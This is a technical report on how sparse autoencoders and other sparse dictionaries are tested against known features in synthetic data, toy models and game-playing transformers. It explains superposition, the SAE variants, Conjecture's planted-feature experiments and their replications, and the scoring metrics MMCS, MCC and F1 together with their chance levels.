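# Testing sparse dictionaries against known features: synthetic data, toy models, Othello and chess

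## What a sparse dictionary is and when its true features are known

A sparse dictionary is a list of directions learned from the internal activity of a neural network. Adding up a few of them roughly reproduces any one recorded state of the network. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, build these dictionaries hoping that each direction will stand for one thing the network represents, such as "this text is in French". They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with one hidden layer that learns the directions from unlabelled examples. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) states that, for each true direction in the network, the dictionary should contain a vector close to it.

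Nobody can check a dictionary directly against a language model's true directions, because nobody has a list of them. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer language model and spent quite some time looking for a single number to measure whether the method was working, but reported finding nothing satisfactory. Researchers have therefore also tested dictionaries where they know some or all of the true directions: in artificial data built from chosen directions, very small trained networks, and transformers (the type of network behind language models) that play Othello or chess.

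Papers in this field often use "feature" both for the thing in the network and for the unit that the dictionary learned. Tests compare the two, so this report uses separate terms. A feature is a true property or direction in the data or the model, and a latent is one learned unit of the dictionary. The tests check whether a latent matches any feature.

### Activations, features and superposition

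When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 numbers, which form a vector, or point, in a 512-dimensional space. The individual numbers are often hard to interpret. For example, one neuron in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

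SAEs rest on the assumption that features correspond to directions in this space, and that these directions need not line up with single neurons. This is the linear representation hypothesis. If a feature is present on an input, its direction goes into the activation vector, scaled by how strongly the feature is present:

x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N d_N + b, or in short x = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

Here x is the activation vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i (a vector of length 1), cᵢ is the strength of that feature on this input, and b is a constant offset. The model is sparse because nearly all the cᵢ are zero on any one input. The L0 of the features is the average number of nonzero cᵢ per input.

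In the equation, N, the number of features, can be larger than the number of dimensions. When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, their directions cannot all be perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small trained networks use superposition when features are sparse.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in two dimensions. Each feature is an arrow of length 1, and the arrows point 120 degrees apart. The dot product of the activation vector with a feature's arrow gives a reading of that feature's strength. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. The two negative readings are interference from the first feature. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes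 this interference and makes all three readings correct.

Now let two features be active at strength 1. The readings are ½, ½ and −1. The ReLU sets the negative reading to zero, which leaves the right two features at half their true strength. If all three features are equally active, the arrows cancel and the activation vector is zero, so no method can distinguish this case from one in which no features are active. Superposition therefore depends on few features being active together. A space with more dimensions has far more room than a plane, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

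However, a neuron can respond to several features without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two perpendicular feature directions rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions do not overlap, and reversing the rotation fully recovers the features.

### The sparse autoencoder and its variants

An SAE starts from a large sample of activation vectors, and its training has to find both the directions and the strengths. It has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

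z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The encoder turns x into z, which holds one activation per latent, and the function σ sets most of these to zero. The decoder adds up the latents' directions to give a reconstruction x̂. Column j of W_dec is the decoder vector of latent j, the SAE's candidate for some true dᵢ. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes z for not being sparse, with a weight λ that the experimenter sets. Many versions add a small auxiliary term to revive dead latents, which have stopped firing.

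The experimenter also chooses the number of latents, or width. Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 to 131,072 on the same 512-neuron layer, so a dictionary's width is not an estimate of how many features there are.

The encoder is deliberately simple. Finding the exact sparsest set of strengths that rebuilds x is NP-hard, even when the directions are given. Better approximations than a single linear layer exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that they might be strong enough to extract features that the network itself cannot read. An SAE's encoder, by contrast, resembles one of the network's own layers.

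The variants differ mostly in how they enforce sparsity:

- The L1 SAE, the original form, uses a ReLU for σ and makes S(z) the sum of the latents' activations. The penalty also shrinks the activations of latents that ought to be on.
- TopK SAEs, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, scaled up to 16 million latents, have no penalty. They keep the k largest latents on each input and set the rest to zero.
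- BatchTopK comes from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. It keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n inputs, so some inputs get more than k latents and others fewer.
- In a JumpReLU SAE each latent learns its own threshold and is off below it. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained it by penalising L0 directly, which avoids the shrinkage.
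- A Matryoshka SAE adds up the reconstruction errors of nested subsets of its latents, so that the first few hundred, say, must rebuild the input without help from the rest. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, designed it to keep general latents (punctuation) from losing cases to specialised ones (commas).
- A matching pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, describe it, the method picks the latent whose decoder vector best fits x, subtracts that latent's contribution, picks the best fit to what is left, and goes on for k rounds.

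### Why accurate reconstruction is not enough

The loss measures reconstruction error and sparsity. It can't measure whether the dictionary has found the right directions, because in ordinary use nobody knows them. Researchers hope that a dictionary that reconstructs the data from few latents will have found the features, but it may not, for several reasons.

Gao and colleagues give an extreme example in a footnote. An SAE with unlimited width and one active latent per input can place a latent at practically every point of the space. It then reconstructs everything perfectly with maximal sparsity, but the resulting dictionary has no interesting structure.

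A more realistic failure needs only a few spare latents. Suppose the features "red" and "triangle" have perpendicular directions r and t, and an input contains both at strength 1, so that x = r + t. The correct dictionary uses two latents, with activations that sum to 2. A dictionary with an extra latent pointing along r + t can reconstruct x with that latent alone, at an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions have zero error, but the incorrect dictionary has fewer active latents and a lower L1 penalty, so training can favour it.

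Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a different kind of ambiguity in language models, where a single direction v can carry most of the variation in the activations. One latent along v can reconstruct that variation, but so can two latents along v + u and v − u, because their sideways parts cancel. This works for any sideways direction u, so there are infinitely many exact solutions, and the TopK training objective doesn't favor any of them as long as the SAE stays within its k latents. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, from different random starting points. Of the 50 latents that mattered most to the model's predictions, an average of 47 had no counterpart in another run.

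Here the L1 penalty helps. If u has length 1, producing 2v takes activations that sum to 2√2 with the tilted pair, but only 2 with the aligned latent. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to their TopK SAEs, the share of top latents that recurred between runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. In the red triangle case, the same penalty pushes the dictionary away from the true features. Reconstruction error doesn't reveal that harm or the gain in stability here.

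The dominant direction also distorts the usual score, explained variance, the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but nearly all of that variance lay along one direction. Outside that direction, the same SAEs left 33.0% of the variance unexplained.

These results concern models whose features are unknown, so strictly they show only that the dictionaries disagree with each other or leave something out. If an experimenter plants features in the data, a dictionary can be compared directly with the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 equally frequent features in 100 dimensions and gave their SAEs the correct width and L0. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but came close to only 3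 of the 3,200 directions, while a TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. A score of 67% is poor for this data, which has no noise, because the true dictionary with the right strengths would explain all the variance. The same judgment can't be made for a language model, because nobody knows how much variance its true dictionary would explain.

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts an older theorem on when a sparse decomposition is unique. The theorem requires that no two different combinations of at most k directions produce the same vector, which is known as the spark condition. (The three arrows on the sheet of paper violate it at k = 3, since all three together give the same vector as none.) If two dictionaries meet this condition and both rebuild a sufficiently varied dataset exactly, using at most k latents per input, they are the same up to the order and scaling of their latents.

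The theorem's "sufficiently varied" examples can be a suitable set of k × C(N, k)² examples, which guarantees uniqueness. Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of N. With 16 features, three active at a time, that is 940,800 examples. With thousands of features and dozens active, it is more than anyone could collect. That many examples are sufficient but not necessary. Song and colleagues planted 16 features in 8 dimensions and trained SAEs on 50,000 examples. The directions of the TopK SAEs matched the planted ones at 0.97 on average, where 1 is perfect, while L1 SAEs reached 0.63. But trained SAEs do not rebuild language-model activations exactly, so the theorem does not cover them, and the overlap between two runs on the same data has been as low as 30%.

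### How much the tester knows

Places to test a dictionary, or testbeds, differ in how much of the truth is available. From most to least:

| Testbed | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Every feature's direction, and its strength on every input | Nothing |
| Toy superposition models | The input features; their directions, once training is over and the weights are there to read | Which features the network will keep, and how it will arrange them |
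| Formal languages, hidden Markov processes | The process that generates the sequences | How the network encodes that process, if it does |
| Othello and chess models | Many facts about each position | How the network encodes those facts, and what else it represents |

With synthetic data, the experimenter picks the directions dᵢ, draws the strengths cᵢ at random and computes x from the equation above. The SAE is the only trained network involved.

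In a toy superposition model the experimenter still chooses the input features, but a small network learns to represent them in a narrower layer and may not keep them all. When Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features and two dimensions, it stored only the two most important features when all five were often active. At 80% sparsity, with each feature absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A tester therefore has to check the trained weights to see which features the network stored before counting a missing feature as an error in the dictionary.

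A formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules, for example all sequences of correctly nested brackets. A hidden Markov process moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. For either one, the experimenter can work out what an ideal predictor would have to track, such as how many brackets are still open. The network may represent this information in some other form, or use a shortcut instead.

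Networks trained on board games are a step closer to ordinary language models. The network trains on transcripts of moves, and the rules of the game determine the whole position after each move, so there are hundreds of yes-or-no facts to look for, such as "there is a knight on f3". Shi and colleagues point out that such a list may include properties that the network encodes poorly, and that it omits anything else the network represents. Testers address the first problem by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers fitted with labels, to see whether a property can be read from the activations at all. They have no comparable remedy for features missing from the list.

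On any testbed, a tester wants to know whether the dictionary found the known features, what the unmatched latents are, and whether the result carries over to a language model.

What it means for a latent to match no known feature depends on the testbed. In synthetic data the list of features is complete, so such a latent is a mistake (a mixture, a duplicate or noise). In a chess model it might be a mistake, or it might be a real feature, perhaps a strategic pattern, that nobody listed.

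On the third, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend synthetic data as a lower bound. The linear model that SAEs are designed for holds there by construction, so an SAE that fails on synthetic data has little hope on a real network. Success on planted features doesn't show whether a language model's features are anything like them. The argument also assumes that the synthetic data is no harder than real data. Korznikov and colleagues drew their 3,200 directions at random and made the features fire independently of each other, whereas features of text presumably come in families and tend to occur together. Experiments are needed to determine whether these relationships make features harder or easier to recover.

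## The basic planted-feature test, as first run in 2022 and 2023

The basic test of a dictionary method is to plant features in artificial data, train a dictionary on that data without revealing the features, and count how many it finds. Researchers in signal processing ran this test years before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. They wanted dictionaries for tasks such as compressing images, and they called the directions in a dictionary atoms.

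### Origins in signal processing

In the mid-2000s Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein introduced K-SVD, a dictionary-learning algorithm that alternates between two steps. It finds sparse strengths that fit the data with the current directions, then adjusts the directions one by one to improve the fit. For a test in *K-SVD and its Non-Negative Variant for Dictionary Design*, they drew 30 random directions in 20 dimensions and made 1,000 signals, each a mixture of seven directions plus noise. K-SVD recovered 94% to 100% of the directions as long as the signal was at least 100 times as powerful as the noise. In a similar test they counted a direction as recovered if its cosine similarity to the closest learned direction was above 0.99, ignoring sign. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular.)

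Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, worked out when an L1 penalty should lead to the true dictionary. They considered dictionaries that rebuild the data exactly, and scored each by the total size of the strengths it needs. The true dictionary is very likely a local minimum, meaning that no small change to it lowers this total, if its directions are not too similar to each other and there are at least C × K log K examples. Here K is the number of directions and C depends on how sparse the data is. The uniqueness theorem that Song and colleagues adapted requires far more examples.

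The proof covers only dictionaries with as many directions as dimensions, so it leaves out superposition. *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) extended the result to larger dictionaries. Even then, training is guaranteed to succeed only if it starts close enough to the local minimum.

No method can recover the order of the directions, because shuffling them along with their strengths leaves the data unchanged. Scoring therefore has to start by matching learned directions with true ones.

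### Planting features for a sparse autoencoder

In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, tried the test on an SAE and described it in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They were not sure beforehand that an SAE trained to reconstruct the data would also find the planted directions.

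They made the data as follows:

1. Draw 512 feature directions at random in 256 dimensions, all of length 1.
2. Give each feature a probability of being active. To correlate these probabilities, draw a vector from a normal distribution with a random covariance matrix, and convert each entry to a number between 0 and 1.
3. Shrink the probabilities exponentially along the list of features, so that some features are common and others rare. Then rescale them so that five features are active on average.
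4. Switch each feature on or off at random according to its probability, and give each active feature a strength between 0 and 1.
5. Add up the active directions, scaled by their strengths.

The features are correlated only in that they get related probabilities of switching on. Once these probabilities are set, each feature switches on independently of the others.

The SAE had a ReLU encoder and decoder vectors of length 1. Its width J was 512 at first, the true number of features. The loss was

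loss = ‖x − x̂‖²/256 + (α/J) Σ zⱼ

where α is the L1 coefficient. The division by J caused trouble later.

The team scored a dictionary by finding the closest latent to each of the 512 planted features and averaging the cosine similarities. This average is called the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). A perfect dictionary scores 1, while 512 random directions would score about 0.2 in this space.

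The SAE recovered the features when the L1 coefficient was between about 0.03 and 0.3. Too many latents were active at once below that range, and too few above it. When the coefficient was too low, the SAE could also reach a low reconstruction error despite a poor MMCS.

The team then varied the dictionary width. Dictionaries with one to eight times as many latents as features still recovered almost all the features, and the MMCS fell only slowly beyond that. Nobody knows the right width for a language model, and this result suggested that one could choose a large width. However, MMCS counts only the latent that best matches each feature, so an SAE with 4,096 latents could score 1 even if 3,584 of them were useless.

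Wider dictionaries also seemed to need larger L1 coefficients, so the team had to search over both settings together.

### Choosing the settings without the answer

Researchers can't choose the width and L1 coefficient for a language model by measuring MMCS with the true features, because those features are unknown. The team therefore looked for properties of the trained SAEs that would indicate the right settings, and tested these indicators on the synthetic data.

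The first was dead latents. Almost none appeared when the dictionary had no more latents than there were features, but some appeared when the width or the L1 coefficient was too large. The largest dictionary with no dead latents had exactly as many latents as there were features, and the highest L1 coefficient at which it had none was 0.177, which was within the good range.

The losses were another clue to which L1 coefficients worked well. As the coefficient rose, the reconstruction error stayed roughly constant over a range and then jumped. The L1 term also had a flat range, and the MMCS was high where the two ranges overlapped.

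The team also compared dictionaries of different widths with each other. They reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so dictionaries that agree have probably found the truth. They computed the MMCS between each dictionary and the larger ones, treating the smaller dictionary's latents as if they were the features. What they expected depended on the widths:

- If both dictionaries have the right width, both learn the true features and agree.
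- If only the larger one is too wide, its spare latents die or duplicate others. The score ignores them, so agreement stays high.
- If the smaller one is too narrow, it may merge features that often occur together, which lowers the agreement.
- If both are too wide, the smaller one's dead latents have no close counterparts, which also lowers the agreement.

Agreement should therefore peak at the true width, and the team reported that it did. But a narrow dictionary might instead learn the most common features correctly and leave out the rest. It would then agree very well with larger dictionaries. In the team's plot, agreement seems to peak at half the true width.

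### The same signs on a small transformer

The team next trained a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then SAEs on the 1,024 neurons of each layer. For these SAEs, the signs did not indicate a single dictionary width. No latents died even in a dictionary of 102,400, which would suggest more than 100,000 features. The combined loss dropped sharply at around 1,000 latents and had a flat region at around 32,000, but no clear peak. Agreement between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4.

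Conjecture offered several possible explanations. The dictionaries might have been too small or undertrained, or the activations might contain noise that the synthetic data lacked. A feature in a language model might also correspond to a spread of directions instead of a single one. Sharkey later regretted publishing the figure of 100,000 features, because many people read too much into it despite the caveats.

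A few months later, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2023), in *Minor sparse coding update*, tried again with harder synthetic data and an easier transformer. The data now had eight features per dimension instead of two, and the features' frequencies followed a power law. The transformer had only 64 neurons per layer. The plots for the synthetic data and the transformer now looked much more alike, and the team suspected that undertraining had caused most of the earlier mismatch. They couldn't confirm this from the comparison because they had changed both the data and the transformer. They also stopped using the loss as an indicator.

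The slides list what a random sample of 31 latents responded to. One responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". The team marked six as polysemantic (responding to unrelated things), some with a question mark.

### What the replications found

Conjecture's code was proprietary. In June 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs rebuilt the synthetic experiment and released their code with *[Replication] Conjecture’s Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. They reported that they had replicated the results, and that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai had too.

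Two weeks later, in *[Replication] Conjecture’s Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, they moved on to a transformer with 128 neurons per layer. They found that wider dictionaries had seemed to need larger L1 coefficients only because the original loss divided the L1 term by the dictionary's width. Doubling the width halved the penalty on each latent's activation, so the coefficient had to double to make up for it. Without the division, which Sharkey later called "pretty silly", one coefficient worked for a broad range of widths.

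They also looked at the individual similarities behind the average agreement score. Some latents had very close counterparts in larger dictionaries. The rest clustered around a similarity of 0.25 to 0.4, about what random directions would give. Wider dictionaries had more latents with close counterparts, but the number without them grew faster, so the average fell with width.

The replication couldn't confirm that undertraining caused the poor agreement. More training helped, but so slowly that it was unclear whether the dictionaries would ever fully agree. Liu's more recent paper, *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tested SAEs on a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic. Reconstruction error levelled off within 20 passes through the data, but agreement between SAEs with different random starting points kept rising for more than 1,000 passes before levelling off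 at 0.73. Undertraining is therefore a plausible cause of poor agreement, since an SAE's loss can level off long before its directions settle, but some disagreement may remain however long the SAEs train.

Full agreement between runs would not prove that the directions are right, since every run could learn the same mistaken latent, such as the "red triangle" one. A tester with synthetic data would notice the mistake by checking the latents against the list of true features, but the replicators had no such list for their transformer.

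### Assumptions that later tests dropped

The first synthetic dataset was probably much easier than a language model's activations. It had no noise and only two features per dimension, whereas Korznikov and colleagues later planted 32 per dimension. Later generators also make some features depend on others, as "poodle" depends on "dog", and directly make some features more likely to occur together.

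Later tests also scored the dictionary differently. If one latent points halfway between two perpendicular features, it is the best match for both, and each feature contributes 0.71 to the MMCS even though the dictionary has found neither. Newer scores avoid this by matching features and latents one to one. MMCS also compares only directions, so a latent with the right direction scores well even if it is active on the wrong inputs or at the wrong strength.

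Many later tests also replaced the L1 penalty, which shrinks the activations, with TopK or other variants that don't. The shrinkage occurs even when a single latent has to reconstruct the number 2. If the loss is the squared error plus the activation z, then (2 − z)² + z is lowest at z = 1.5. Sharkey listed this shrinkage among the problems that SAEs still had.

### From synthetic data to language models

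Two papers applied the method to language models in the autumn of 2023, both involving people who had worked on the synthetic experiments. Cunningham and Riggs helped lead one, which Sharkey supervised, and Bricken helped lead the other. Bricken and colleagues wrote that toy models with a known ground truth had been crucial to their early progress. Language models have no list of planted features to check against, so both teams needed substitutes.

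Cunningham and colleagues mainly tested whether the latents were interpretable. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a latent and described what the latent responded to. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activations on other passages. The latent's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. SAE latents scored higher on average than neurons, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last.

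They also tested whether latents affected the model's behaviour by running it on two versions of a sentence with different names and copying latents' activations from one run to the other. Changing the model's prediction took fewer edits with latents than with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

When they varied the L1 coefficient, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no bend in the curve to mark a best setting. They took this as some evidence that there's no single correct way to split up the activations, but said that confirming it would take many more experiments.

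Bricken and colleagues came closer to a test against known properties. They picked a few latents that seemed to respond to something easy to define, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, and for each one wrote a formula to estimate how likely a piece of text was to be of that kind. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text, but 81% of the text on which their Arabic latent was active. The correlation between the latent's activation and the formula's score was 0.74. The latent was inactive on some Arabic text, such as certain cases of the prefix "al-", where another latent was active instead.

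This shows that particular latents closely track real properties of the text. But the team started from latents and looked for properties to match, and they chose ones that were easy to check. A planted-feature test starts from the features, so it can also measure how many the dictionary missed.

Later work has cast doubt on some of these substitutes. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that measures of SAE quality were broadly similar for trained transformers and ones with random weights. Random weights contain nothing learned from text, so good scores on these measures can't show that a dictionary has found features the network learned. Tests of a latent's effect on the model's predictions are probably less vulnerable to this objection. For example, when Bricken and colleagues switched off the Arabic latent, their model lost some of its ability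 to predict Arabic text, an ability that a random network doesn't have.

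## Scoring how well planted features are recovered

Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), the score Conjecture used in 2022, can be high even for a dictionary that has merged features or filled most of its width with useless latents. Newer scores detect some of these faults, but none detects all, so a tester has to report a few scores. The tester also needs to know the score of a dictionary of random directions, which can be high in a small test.

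### What counts as recovery

The data can't determine the order of the latents or the lengths of their decoder vectors. Doubling a decoder vector and halving its latent's activations doesn't change the reconstruction. Song and colleagues therefore treat two dictionaries as equivalent if reordering the latents and multiplying each decoder vector by some nonzero number turns one into the other. In practice, scores use cosine similarity, which ignores length.

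Many scores also ignore sign, so a latent that points directly away from a feature can count as a match. This makes sense when activations can be negative, because a negative activation reverses the latent's direction. In most SAEs activations can't be negative, so such a latent can never help to rebuild the feature. Korznikov and colleagues keep the sign for this or a similar reason. A tester should at least state whether the score ignores sign.

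### Scores for directions

Let dᵢ be the direction of feature i and wⱼ the decoder vector of latent j, all of length 1, with N features and L latents. Write Sᵢⱼ = |dᵢ · wⱼ| for their cosine similarity, ignoring sign. The usual scores are:

- Feature-side mean = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ Sᵢⱼ. This is Conjecture's MMCS.
- Latent-side mean = (1/L) Σⱼ maxᵢ Sᵢⱼ.
- Recovered share = the fraction of features with maxⱼ Sᵢⱼ ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold such as 0.8 or 0.9.
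- Mean correlation coefficient (MCC) = (1/min(L, N)) × the largest total of Sᵢⱼ that any one-to-one pairing of features and latents can reach.
- Uniqueness = the number of different features that are the best match of at least one latent, divided by L.

The pairing in MCC comes from the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that finds the best pairing without trying them all. The name comes from independent component analysis, an older technique for separating mixed signals. (The abbreviation also stands for Matthews correlation coefficient, an unrelated score for classifiers.)

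Suppose there are three features, f₁, f₂ and f₃, whose directions are the three axes of an ordinary space. A dictionary has learned three latents, with these cosine similarities:

| Latent | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The dictionary has found f₁ and f₃ exactly. Its second latent is a mixture that leans towards f₁, and nothing represents f₂ properly.

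The feature-side mean averages the largest number in each column, which gives (1 + 0.6 + 1)/3 = 0.867. The latent-side mean averages the largest number in each row, which gives (1 + 0.8 + 1)/3 = 0.933. It is higher because it counts the second latent's 0.8 similarity to f₁, which the first latent already matches perfectly. MCC must pair the second latent with f₂, because the other two features have perfect matches, so it is also 0.867. Uniqueness is 2/3, because two latents have f₁ as their best match.

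Here MCC equals the feature-side mean, but the two differ when one latent is the best match for two features. If the latents are instead (0.71, 0.71, 0) and two copies of (0, 0, 1), the feature-side mean counts the merged latent twice and is (0.71 + 0.71 + 1)/3 = 0.80. MCC matches each latent to only one feature, so one feature is paired with a copy of (0, 0, 1), with similarity zero, and the score falls to 0.57. The latent-side mean is 0.90, although the dictionary has recovered only one of the three features.

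A dictionary made of copies of a single planted feature gets a perfect latent-side mean of 1. Its uniqueness is low, but uniqueness doesn't measure how close each match is, so it can be high for latents that resemble none of the planted features.

None of the averages shows how the similarities are spread. A mean of 0.867 could come from two perfect matches and one poor one, as in the first example, or from three mediocre ones. The recovered share distinguishes these cases, since at a threshold of 0.9 it is 2/3 in the first and zero in the second.

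The score also depends on the threshold. A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of 37 degrees, and 0.9 is 26 degrees. At 0.8, 36% of the latent's squared length lies outside the feature's direction, and the mixed latent in the example would just pass as a match for f₁. Any threshold above 0.71 at least prevents one latent from matching two perpendicular features. Korznikov and colleagues used 0.8, while the K-SVD tests of the 2000s required 0.99.

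### What random directions score

Random directions in a space of n dimensions have cosine similarities spread around zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The largest of L random draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 ln L) standard deviations out. So the best of L random latents has a cosine similarity with a given feature of about

√(2 ln L / n)

This gives 0.40 for Korznikov and colleagues' test, with 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions. For the benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, which has 768 dimensions and a recommended width of 4,096, it gives 0.15. The exact distribution puts the averages slightly lower, at about 0.37 and 0.14. (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso print the formula without the 2, which makes the chance level too low.)

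The score expected by chance falls quickly with the number of dimensions and rises very slowly with the number of latents, so it is mainly a concern in small tests. In Song and colleagues' test with 16 features in 8 dimensions, the L1 SAEs had an MCC of 0.63. But 16 random directions would score about 0.6, so by this measure the SAEs had learned almost nothing. An L1 SAE on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark also scored about 0.60, but that is far above chance in 768 dimensions.

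The L1 SAEs may also have had too few latents in the small test. Song and colleagues drew feature strengths from a normal distribution, so about half were negative. A ReLU latent can't have a negative activation, so a feature whose strength can be positive or negative needs two opposite latents. The L1 SAEs would have needed 32 latents but had 16. The TopK encoder in the paper's proof keeps negative values, and if the trained one did too, it avoided this problem.

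Uniqueness also has a chance level, which is high when there are many more features than latents, because random latents then mostly match different features. With 4,096 latents and 16,384 features, random directions would score about 0.88. Matching pursuit SAEs scored 0.83 on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark at an L0 of 25, so their latents shared features more often than random ones would. With equal numbers of latents and features, chance is about 0.63.

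The formula overshoots in very small spaces. It is easier to generate a random dictionary of the same width and run it through the same scoring code.

### Scores for firings

None of these scores checks whether a latent is active on the right inputs. To score firings, a tester treats each latent as a detector for its matching feature:

- Precision = of the inputs on which the latent fires, the share on which the feature is active.
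- Recall = of the inputs on which the feature is active, the share on which the latent fires.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Plain accuracy would be useless here because most features are rare. If a feature is active on one input in 2,000, a latent that never fires is right 99.95% of the time. F1 can be misleadingly high for common features. The most common features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark are active on about 40% of inputs, and a latent that fires on every input would get an F1 of 0.57 for such a feature.

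In the three-latent example, suppose each feature is active on 10% of inputs, independently of the others. The first and third latents fire exactly when they should, and the mixed latent fires whenever f₁ or f₂ is active. Its direction makes f₁ its best match. Its recall for f₁ is perfect, but it also fires on many inputs where only f₂ is active, so its precision is 0.53 and its F1 is 0.69. The average over the three latents is 0.90, which hardly suggests that a feature is missing. This average is taken over latents, so a feature that no latent matches doesn't lower it. (Coverage, a score used on board games, averages F1 over features instead.)

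A simple control shows why directions and firings need separate scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tests an SAE whose decoder vectors have been shuffled among its latents. The set of directions is the same, so the SAE's MCC doesn't change. The encoder is also unchanged, but each latent now adds the wrong direction when it fires, so the SAE can no longer reconstruct its inputs.

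Chanin also ran this control on an SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B, using common benchmarks for language models. One of these, sparse probing, trains a small classifier to predict a property of the text from a few latents' activations, without using the decoder. The shuffled SAE scored 0.857 and the original 0.858. On RAVEL, which tests whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity without disturbing others, the original scored 0.70 and the shuffled SAE 0.29, the same as a random SAE.

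With planted features, the tester can detect the shuffling by matching latents to features by direction and then scoring their firings, because F1 falls sharply. If the tester matches by firings instead, F1 stays high, and only comparing the matched directions will reveal the shuffling. Testers should therefore report how they matched latents to features.

Even in ordinary SAEs, one kind of score can fall while the other holds steady or rises. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types at different levels of sparsity. As L0 rose, F1 fell steadily for four of the types, and for the fifth, Matryoshka, it peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30. MCC rose gently or levelled off. Extra firings lower precision, but a latent that fires too often can still point in the right direction. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results for BatchTopK SAEs, F1 dropped from 0.82 to 0.73 between an L0 of 20 and 25 while MCC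 stayed at about 0.75, so choosing the sparsity by MCC alone would give a worse detector.

The result also depends on what counts as firing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count any activation above zero. Suppose a latent responds strongly to all 100 inputs containing its feature, and very weakly to 300 others because of interference. At a threshold of zero, its precision is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.40. A slightly higher threshold removes the weak responses and raises F1 to 1. In the same paper, linear probes reached an F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.88 for the best SAE. Part of this gap may be because each probe had its own tuned threshold and the latents did not.

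Features can be weakly active too. In Conjecture's data, activation strengths were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so one activation in 20 had a strength below 0.05. Missing one of these lowers recall as much as missing a strong one.

MCC and F1 don't measure whether activations are the right size. An L1 SAE that halves every activation could score 1 on both. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's software reports the length of the reconstruction relative to the input, which reveals the shrinkage. A tester can also correlate each latent's activation with the strength of its feature.

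### Dictionaries of the wrong width

If a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, it can't recover every feature. With 4,096 latents and 16,384 features, at most a quarter of the features can have their own latent. The feature-side mean then depends on both the quality of the latents and the number of features left out.

MCC averages over the smaller of the two sets, so here it measures the quality of the latents. It is the better choice for comparing narrow dictionaries, but it leaves out the missing features. One of Chanin's controls is an oracle with the 4,096 most common features as its decoder vectors and their exact strengths as its activations. This oracle scores 1 on both MCC and F1, even though it has no latents for the other 12,288 features. The tester should report the recovered share next to MCC, preferably broken down by how common the features are.

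If the dictionary is wider than the list of features, MCC averages over the features and leaves out the surplus latents. Song and colleagues used an SAE with 160 latents for 80 features and got an MCC of 0.95, which covers only the 80 best-matching latents. The other 80 could be duplicates, mixtures or noise, and the latent-side mean includes them. Uniqueness is harder to interpret here because it can't exceed the ratio of features to latents (N/L), which is one half.

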